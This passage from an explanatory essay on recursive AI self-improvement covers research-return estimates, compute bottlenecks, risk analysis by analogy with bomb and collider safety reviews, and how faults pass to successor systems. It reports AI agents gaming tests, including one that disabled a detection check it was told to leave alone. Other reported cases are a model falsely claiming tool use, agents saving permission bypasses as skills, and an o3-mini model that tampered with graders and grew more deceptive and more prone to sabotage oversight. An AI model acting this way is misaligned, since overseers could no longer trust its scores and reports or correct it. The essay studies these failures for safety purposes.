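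Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out better scaffolds and improvements made after a model's main training. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, though even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers, which could push r up or down. They think the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise.

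The sources that find r above 1 do not independently confirm one another. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report, also co-authored the paper by Chan and colleagues, and both works rely on estimates from Epoch. At most, the figures support the conclusion that an r above 1 is plausible, and perhaps more likely than not.

### What could hold the process back

All of these estimates assume that labour is the only input to research. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and a million AI researchers without it might not achieve much.

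In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily these companies could substitute labour for computing power. If substitution is easy, AI researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better, but if it is hard, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do.

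Whether improvements would compound depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% of the computing power of a company's largest training run. With a fixed stock of chips, the company can run the same number of experiments however efficient its software becomes. On that assumption, Chan and colleagues find evidence that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. But if an experiment only has to reach a fixed level of performance, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of experiments the company can run, and computing power limits research less as the workforce grows.

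Nobody has settled which assumption is right. Developers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, which supports relying on small experiments. But some ideas work only at large scale, so small experiments would miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings on substitution inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of that paper, so this is partly a judgement on their own work.

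Even a severe bottleneck need not keep progress near its present pace. Economists often combine two inputs, such as labour L and experiments E, in a formula like this:

research output = (a · L^ρ + (1−a) · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number a is the weight of labour. When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. This is because L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows, leaving only the second term. If labour and experiments start equal in size and weight, output can rise by at most 2^5, or 32 times.

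The ceiling depends heavily on the weight. If a is 0.7, the ceiling is about 400, and if a is 0.3, it is about 6. Cunningham and colleagues show that for a company that spends efficiently, the weight equals labour's share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the ceiling near 8. Progress could not stay at the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output no longer grew. But at 30 times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take 12 days, and even at 8 times, it would take about six and a half weeks.

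The stock of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, and it can fail for political reasons. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could limit progress too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can avoid this limit by training on problems that a computer can check. Much of AI research provides feedback just as quickly, because an agent can change the training code and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, an agent may have to wait for laboratory results.

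AI abilities could accelerate unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most economic work needs. The feedback can continue even if only the narrow abilities improve. A system could therefore become superhuman at making training cheaper while improving slowly at tasks where success is hard to score. This gap may not last long, since such a system might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any task.

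There may also be parts of research that AI systems cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this possibility in a growth model where more efficient software supplies more AI labour, while more capable software shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, research capacity grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective computing power grows, and the rate at which the limit imposed by human-only tasks eases as their share shrinks. If AI systems became cheaper every month but never learned to choose a good research question, the second rate would be zero and there would be no intelligence explosion, however much efficiency improved.

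A narrower version of the problem may already be common. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's computing needs to zero, the total falls only by half. Similarly, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for this reason. A spurt ends when the parts that AI systems can improve have no room left for improvement, unless the systems have by then learned to improve the other parts.

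The most obvious limit on how quickly one generation of models can follow another is the months a full training run takes. Developers can avoid this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or shorten it by using efficiency gains to finish training sooner. Forethought argues that shortening training in this way could allow progress to keep accelerating. But with a fixed stock of chips, a method that is twice as efficient can produce either the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

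### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

These arguments mostly concern full automation. Cunningham and eight other economists ask whether today's feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1.

Improvements would compound if the product of three numbers exceeded 1: the return to research, how much a better model adds to research, and how much better AI becomes when software gets more efficient. The return to research is estimated at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling the effective computing power behind a model is estimated to add about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Nobody knows how much a better model adds to research, but for the product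 to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable benefit for engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

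The true figure is probably lower than 9%. People tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely did. Research also needs more than labour, so a fourfold gain in engineering would produce a smaller gain in research overall.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The same paper lists another estimate by Ho, in which all software improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure were changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

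The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors write that they do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues go further, saying that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

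The best evidence for the sceptics is the pace of progress over the last few years, which even Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, describe as rapid but largely steady. During that time AI systems took over most of the coding at the leading companies. Those companies also doubled or tripled their staff every year, and the world's stock of AI chips more than tripled annually. If AI had been contributing strongly to progress in addition to this growth in staff and chips, progress should have sped up noticeably.

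AI may have added such a push, but harder problems cancelled it out. Or coding may never have been what held research back, in which case automating it would have had little effect until AI systems could do the rest. In that case, a steady record is weak evidence of what will happen once the last major human task is automated. In August 2025, forecasters thought a sharp acceleration was unlikely but far from negligible. Experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 8%. They made these forecasts before most of the automation of 2026.

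### Fast growth without an explosion

The case for analysing self-improvement beforehand holds even if progress has no vertical asymptote and r is below 1. Forethought works through an example in which r is 0.7 and software takes one month to double when full automation begins. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This meets the definition of a fizzle, but software still becomes about 30 times better in less than a year. These gains would also start from systems that could already do all AI research.

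Ord makes the same point with a simpler case, in which automation makes progress ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. The shape of the curve does not change, but each year brings what would have been a decade of progress. He thinks this alone would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, including too little time for safety research and for society to respond.

A minimum time between model generations helps less than one might expect. If a new model still takes three months to train but progress is ten times faster, each model is ahead of the last by what would take two and a half years at today's pace. People would have a few months to test each model before the next, but it would be much less familiar. Ord worries that such large jumps would take away the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrive.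 If developers shortened the time between models, the jumps would be smaller, but people would have less time to examine each one.

A developer therefore cannot rely on its own growth figures to find out whether it has started something dangerous, because they are too noisy to show whether a process is accelerating. By the time an acceleration was unmistakable, several successors might already be running. Generation time is easier to measure than r, and a company can measure it before automating anything further. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading developers to report it, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models are trained on problems with checkable answers.

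## What it means to analyse the consequences beforehand

If developers cannot get a timely warning from growth figures, they have to analyse the consequences before the process starts. Suppose a company's AI model already writes and runs experiments, and the company plans to let it choose the experiments and train its successor on what it learns. The company would have to finish its analysis before making this change.

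### What a prior analysis has to deliver

Companies already do several things that resemble a prior analysis. They forecast abilities, for instance by predicting that a model will match their best researchers within a year. Even an accurate forecast does not show what the model would do with that ability, or whether anyone should let the model use it.

Companies also test finished models. This works for most products because a faulty one can be kept in the laboratory. But self-improvement happens inside the laboratory, so a successor that fails its test may already have spent weeks helping to build the next one. Monitoring a run can catch trouble sooner, if someone has decided beforehand which readings are alarming and who may stop the run. Otherwise the staff must decide both during the run, while all their usual measures look good. A company that promises to build superintelligence safely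 has only stated its good intentions, because it has described the outcome it wants and none of the others.

A developer doing a prior analysis has to work out the range of possible outcomes, from self-improvement that stalls to a system far more capable than its makers. For the bad outcomes, the developer has to trace how the current system could lead to the harm, because people can block only the paths they have thought of. The developer also has to set conditions for starting that are specific enough to test. For example, "Outside testers will have tried a thousand times to get the model to tamper with its own scoring, and failed" is a better condition than "We will have adequate safeguards."

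The developer must also specify which observation would require stopping the process, who would have the authority to stop it, and what means of stopping it would still work at that stage. The exercise is an analysis, rather than a justification, only if it could end in a decision not to go ahead.

Each further handover is a separate start, so it needs its own analysis. An analysis of a model choosing its experiments does not cover the same model revising the tests used to judge its successor.

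### Checking each change

The analysis can be built into the system, so that it checks every change to itself before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that does this. It starts with two programs, one that works on whatever problem the machine faces and another that searches for proofs. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about its surroundings, and with a utility function, a formula that scores how well its future goes. The machine switches to new code only when the proof searcher has found a proof that switching now would bring higher expected utility than leaving the current code alone.

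This comparison is demanding because a machine that leaves its code alone can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching is better therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best one available, given the machine's resources, axioms and utility function.

To keep this certainty, the machine has to pass up some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs would take too long to find.

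In practice, almost every interesting change falls into one of those groups. Even a change that seems clearly beneficial, such as giving a coding agent an extra tool for running tests, can confuse an agent whose model learned to work in a different setting, and nobody knows how to derive that effect from axioms.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a rewrite would increase utility as the formula defines it. If the formula left out something people care about, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite would increase utility. Its designers would still have to analyse the formula themselves before switching it on.

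The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries out changes instead of proving anything about them. It started with one simple coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed, so only the code around it could change.

In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The program seldom picks low scorers, but they always have some chance. This proved useful, since the best agent's ancestors included two versions that had scored worse than their parents.

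After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were fairly mundane, such as adding a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. This is close to the comparison Pu and colleagues want as evidence of recursion, and it suggests the later agents had become better at improving agents.

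A search can also overstate how good its best agent is. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search, about seven points more than on the full set. The highest scorer among dozens of versions tends to have been partly lucky. But luck does not explain most of the gain. When both agents ran on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the original agent solved 19%.

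The underlying model sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it had not, and in a side experiment Zhang, Hu and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented this. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It had disabled something the test needed to detect the fault, although it had been told to leave that part alone.

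The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming happened more often when the code was visible. They caught the cheat only after the system had stored the agent as its best result, which was correct by the system's own standard.

Some later systems consider whether a change helps in the long run. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which approximates Schmidhuber's ideal by judging an agent by all its descendants. This is a better measure of long-term benefit, but the evidence arrives after the system has made the change and built on it.

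Decisions made before the first round kept the Darwin Gödel Machine safe. Its makers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from the rest of the computer. They also limited each run's time, let agents change only their own Python code, and kept a full record of the changes. They are confident that the work was never unsafe, but say that scaled-up versions could be. They reached that judgment by thinking about the whole process, since no test score could have provided it.

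### Deciding whether to start

The best-known examples of analysing consequences beforehand come from physics, where researchers have twice had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the world. During the Second World War, J. Robert Oppenheimer considered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), the physicist Emil Konopinski demonstrated that this could not happen. Enrico Fermi still took joking bets on whether it would in the hours before the first bomb test, in July 1945.

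The surviving write-up, Los Alamos report LA-602, dates from August 1946. In it Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that radiation would carry away. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where they lacked measurements they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as treating nitrogen nuclei as far more reactive than they probably are, and they still found that the losses were larger.

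This is a good model of how to analyse one path to disaster. The three physicists found the quantity that would have to exceed another for the disaster to happen, and put a limit on it. As Kent (2003) notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they also acknowledged that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way that they had not analysed, and thought further work highly desirable.

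The decision based on the physics was less careful. Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would produce such a number. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, he was told that Compton had probably made it up. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's public reply to a professor who had repeated the figure in 1975, in which he called ignition "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities. If Compton's account is right, one of the people in charge used a number with no basis to decide whether the risk to the world was acceptable.

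Particle colliders raised a similar question half a century later. Critics of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself. The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have caused high-energy collisions for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. One group of physicists used this evidence to calculate that the risk was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years of operation.

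Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. A second group gave several limits, and the weakest allowed 60,000. In an earlier draft, this group had said that a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error. It withdrew the remark after Kent objected, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get its approval renewed based on the corrected paper.

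These numbers are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent says that physicists generally find the theoretical case against strangelets convincing. He objects that nobody had decided in advance how small the risk needed to be. He calculates that it would have to be below about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year to match existing policy on radiation hazards, even if future generations were given no value. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable limit ahead of time, do the research well before the experiment, and involve experts who have no stake in it.

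The reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva made a stronger case in 2008, when people feared it would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. They gave three arguments, each in case the previous one was wrong. The first was that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. The second was that a black hole would keep its electric charge, so dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. The third was that black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have swallowed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

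A developer of self-improving AI can copy this method but little of its content. The physicists had well-tested laws for most of their calculations, but no comparable theory connects how people train an AI system with what its successors will do. There is also no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because RSI has not been occurring in nature for billions of years. And an AI system might behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem the physicists did not have with nitrogen.

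The probabilities also differ greatly. The physicists wanted to confirm that a risk was practically nil, whereas *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. These estimates are rough and contested, but the paper argues that this is normal in risk management, where people often have to rely on expert judgement because they can't delay the decision until they have something better.

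Igniting the atmosphere is an all-or-nothing event, but an AI company can hand over a small part of the work to AI systems, see what happens and revise its analysis before handing over more. This helps only if the early steps resemble the later ones.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

A safety report may also contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they have really given the risk on the condition that their argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

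P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The first term is the risk stated in the report, multiplied by the probability that its argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the probability that it is unsound.

Suppose a developer's analysis puts the risk of disaster from a training run at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 5%. The total is then

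0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second part. If the developer refined its calculation until the stated risk was one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the RHIC calculations took about 30 steps. Even if the chance of error at each step were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the risk the calculation was meant to limit.

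The argument that RHIC was safe had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth has survived so far. But even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet that had survived, and would have the same evidence. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they still found the risk to be very small, below one in a trillion a year.

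The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected their 1954 test to produce an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, because they had neglected a crucial reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers missed the reaction even though they understood the underlying theory and knew what was at stake.

The 5% in the example is the hardest number to defend. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anyone knows much about how risky a collider would be if the safety argument failed, and the same is true of AI. But a developer that wants to use a very small number here needs a reason that does not depend on the failed argument.

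A second argument would greatly reduce the risk if its flaws were unrelated to those of the first. If it also had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the total risk would drop to about 1 in 170,000. Two arguments that depended on the same evaluator would give much less protection, since an agent that fooled the evaluator would undermine both.

The formula matters most when somebody claims that a risk is negligible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists who wrote the LHC's black-hole review spoke of a probability below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. The chance that an assumption behind that figure is wrong must be far larger. But if the estimated risk is already 10%, a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed hardly changes it.

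Some people object that the same reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism links the pencil to the disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. A developer of self-improving AI can't give that answer, because critics have described in some detail how such a system could cause a disaster.

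### What an analysis is worth to a single developer

Even a purely self-interested developer can benefit from an imperfect analysis. Conitzer models the decision to start RSI by setting the developer's benefit at 1 and subtracting the damage ratio D, which is the expected harm divided by that benefit. Starting is therefore worth 1 − D, and not starting is worth 0. Competition changes this calculation, so suppose for now that the developer has no rivals and suffers all of the harm itself.

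The developer does not know D. It thinks there is a 90% chance that D is 0.25, which would make RSI a good bet, and a 10% chance that D is 3, which would make it a terrible one. If it starts without finding out, it can expect

0.9 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.1 × (1 − 3) = 0.475

If it learns D first, it starts only in the good case and stays out of the bad one:

0.9 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.675

The knowledge is worth the difference, 0.2, or a fifth of everything the developer hopes to gain. The developer should be willing to give up anything less than that, in money or delay, to get it. In this example, starting without the knowledge also has a positive value, so a developer could estimate that going ahead is better than doing nothing and never ask whether it could do better.

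No real analysis would reveal D for certain. Suppose an analysis detects the bad case only half the time. If it raises no false alarms, the developer can expect 0.575, still well above 0.475. False alarms lower this figure quickly, however, because the good case is so much more likely. If the analysis also stopped the developer in more than about 15% of good cases, starting without any analysis would be the better policy. An analysis therefore has to distinguish the two cases rather than just be cautious.

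The result also depends on who suffers the harm. If the developer bears only a quarter of it, D falls to about 0.06 in the good case and 0.75 in the bad one. The developer then gains by starting in either case, so learning D would not change its decision. The analysis would therefore be worth nothing to the developer, though everyone else would still have good reason to want it.

### Whether anyone can analyse a smarter system

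All of this assumes that an analysis can reveal something about the consequences of building such a system. Sceptics reply that nobody can predict what a system more intelligent than its makers will do, since anyone who could would have to be as intelligent as the system. Good conceded something similar about the machines that would follow the first ultraintelligent one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give a mathematical version of the objection, arguing that whether a self-modification is an improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no single procedure can answer the question correctly for every possible program.

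The mathematical result rules out a method that works for all programs, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible. A developer can also choose to accept only changes that somebody can analyse, as the Gödel machine does. This restriction would exclude some good improvements, perhaps most of them.

Analysis does not always require predicting a system's actions. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves, but can be confident of losing and of seeing only legal moves. Konopinski and his colleagues did not need to follow any particular nitrogen nucleus through the fireball, because calculating the overall energy balance was enough. Similarly, a developer can limit how much computing power a system gets, which files it can alter, what it can reach over a network and how soon a successor may start work. If these limits hold, they constrain the system regardless of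 its reasoning. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote code that nobody had predicted, but they did so inside a sandbox and under a time limit.

The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the limits hold. Unlike nitrogen, a capable system might look for gaps in its sandbox, and the agent that disabled part of its own test found one without being very intelligent. People also learn little about a system's aims by limiting its surroundings, and those aims are what they would most like to know before giving it more freedom. Recent history supports the sceptics here. Conitzer writes that leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the last two years, such as reasoning models arguing themselves out of their safety training, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated these failures.

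The objection is therefore strong against confident claims about the goals of a distant successor, but much weaker against an analysis of one limited handover. It is also an odd reason to go ahead, because a developer that tries and fails to limit the dangers of a process has learned that it does not know what it would be starting. Defenders of rapid development may answer that nobody could ever meet this standard, so it amounts to a ban. They may be right about a fully autonomous process, at least for now.

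### Three kinds of outcome and a very long spreadsheet

The FAR.AI working group of October 2026 attempted one part of a prior analysis, and its leader wanted specific, achievable conditions for starting. According to Conitzer, one person refused to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions.

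They ended up with a long and varied list. Some items were fairly concrete, such as repairing weaknesses in computer security first. Others were vast, such as gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for the world. Somebody wanted to make sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and Conitzer thinks the suggestion was serious.

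Conitzer believes the lists diverged because people had different outcomes in mind. He distinguishes three levels, apart from a process that fizzles out. On the first, RSI produces a much stronger version of today's AI, which easily breaks into computers and proves theorems but acts on the physical world only through existing connections. On the second, AI systems run factories, build robots and perhaps launch probes, but still reason in terms that people can follow. On the third, they understand the world through concepts that people don't have. People would see things changing around them without understanding what was happening, and could not give useful feedback even if the AI asked for it. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey.

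The levels call for different preparations. Better computer security would help a lot on the first level but very little on the third. Requiring human approval for each major step might work on the second level, where people can still follow the reasons, but would be a formality on the third because they no longer could. A developer cannot tell whether its conditions are the right ones until it has some idea which level it is heading for. Conitzer does not know how anyone would argue that the second level is likely but the third is not, and he is unsure whether anybody has thought much about it.

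One working group's failure to agree on conditions is weak evidence that nobody could, since the group met for only two sessions and its members already disliked the idea. A group with months to work and a single handover to consider might do much better. But the members take the problem seriously, and they got stuck on what might happen, which has to come before any discussion of what to require.

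Some people in and around the leading companies hope to automate alignment research, so that AI systems work out how to keep their successors safe. Conitzer sees a use for such help but calls full reliance on it a "Hail Mary". If people start the process and then take no further part, their work on the AI that does the research is the last alignment work they will ever do. They would have to get it right beforehand, and he doubts that they can while they have so little idea of what they are guarding against.

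## How faults and altered goals could pass to successors

If an AI system takes over the work on its successors, its faults may pass to them. A bug in an ordinary program does damage until somebody fixes it, but a bug in a self-improving system can also affect the next version, and by then it may be too late to fix the original.

Gong and colleagues use three ideas from evolution to explain how faults and altered goals could pass to successors. The system produces possible changes to itself (variation), the evaluator decides which of them to keep (selection), and later versions build on those changes (inheritance). A fault can spread this way even if no system in the chain aims to spread it.

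A coding agent might save a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. If the evaluator counts finished repairs, the skill would score well, and the agent would keep using it with no record of why it first seemed acceptable. If the developer then trains a new model on the agent's successful work, that model may learn the same shortcut, and deleting the saved skill would not remove it from the new model.

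Developers have the most control over selection. An evaluator that rejected every repair made by bypassing a permission would have stopped the shortcut at once. Selection can also pass on good habits if the evaluator favours them, but an evaluator can reject only the faults that somebody has thought to check for.

### Six ways a fault can take hold

Gong and colleagues list six forms of the problem, which often overlap. The first is goal drift, in which a system's working priorities move away from what its developers intended. For example, a research agent might gradually come to favour publishable findings over repeating experiments to check its results. No single update has to look alarming, since each one produces more papers.

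Errors can also accumulate. If an agent writes an inaccurate summary of what worked and bases a skill on it, any later success with the skill makes the summary look correct. Similarly, researchers have found that repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can make the output less varied and less accurate. Gong and colleagues warn against counting this decline as a safety failure in itself, because a model can get worse at writing without becoming dangerous.

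Contaminated experience is a problem in the agent's memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that kept a memory of its past cases and ratings. It behaved well for 50 rounds. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, even though no attacker had planted anything in its memory.

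Safeguards can weaken while performance improves. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that operates a computer and trains itself on its own failures. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The evaluator itself may cause faults. Language models that judge other models' answers are known to favour certain styles, or whichever answer comes first. If a developer updates such a judge using answers it has picked, these biases may become stronger. Pu and colleagues cite a case in which the scores used to accept updates kept rising while the answers became less correct, as measured by an outside check.

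The last form is inheritance. The best example is an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), described by Pu and colleagues, that used Hyperagents, the system whose meta-agent rewrites itself. The experimenters tampered with the benchmark so that some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has verified. The meta-agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks.

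Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had not seen before. They still did so after the experimenters let the system evolve further on a clean benchmark. The instruction probably persisted because skipping the check did not lower their scores on the clean tasks, so the evaluator did not favor versions without it. Of the six cases, this one is closest to RSI, because the fault came from the component that writes the improvements.

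Several successors may have the same fault because they inherited it from one another or because they all learned it from the same training data. To find out which, a developer needs records of where each change came from and has to test the successors separately.

### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao and colleagues tested four ways an agent can change itself: training its model, adding to its memory, making or borrowing tools, and rearranging its workflow. They found that safety declined with all four, in systems whose designers had only been trying to improve performance.

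For the first route, the researchers examined models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. These models scored worse on safety tests than they had before the training. The researchers also repeated the training for 200 steps, testing the model every ten. Its safety fell gradually, even though the training problems contained nothing openly harmful.

The effect of memory was larger. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model, spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4% of requests to write malicious code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights did not change. Part of the drop in refusals may come from filling the prompt with advice on getting code to work,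 whether or not the agent wrote that advice.

In another memory experiment, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in which a questionable action had earned good ratings, then gave seven leading models a new case. In one history, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring patients. Given that history, a model offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a patient who had been shot. Several of the models copied the bad pattern in more than 60% of cases, and none behaved unsafely without the memories. This is convincing evidence that agents copy what has scored well, but because the researchers invented the histories, it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would produce such memories.

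In the test of tool reuse, an agent first did a harmless job, such as unpacking a compressed file, and could save the program it wrote. It then got a similar job where careless use of that program would be dangerous. Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of these cases on average. The 76% figure in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model. The test had only 25 cases, and another AI model judged the outcomes.

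The workflow experiment is the clearest example of selection going wrong. A program spent 20 rounds looking for the best way to organise an agent's work on ordinary coding problems. The winning arrangement produced three answers and tended to select more detailed ones. When the request was for malicious code, the more detailed answer was often more dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

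Repairs helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow raised the refusal rate there from 5.6% to 13.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Extra safety training also failed to return one of the self-trained models to its original level of safety.

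These experiments measured whether a system refuses bad requests and notices obvious dangers, but did not look for hidden goals. The systems also did not change the improvement procedures people had written, so the experiments show persistent adaptation rather than RSI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist such damage better. Even so, the designers of these systems had all tested whether their methods raised performance, and those tests would not have revealed the damage.

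### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A fault may also bring others with it. One such fault is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model from the o3-mini family that learned during training to tamper with the tests meant to check its programs. The grader did not detect the tampering, and by the end of training the model was cheating about 80% of the time.

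The researchers then tested the model for other misbehaviour. It had become more deceptive about its tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. In a comparison model that had not learned to cheat, both tendencies declined during training.

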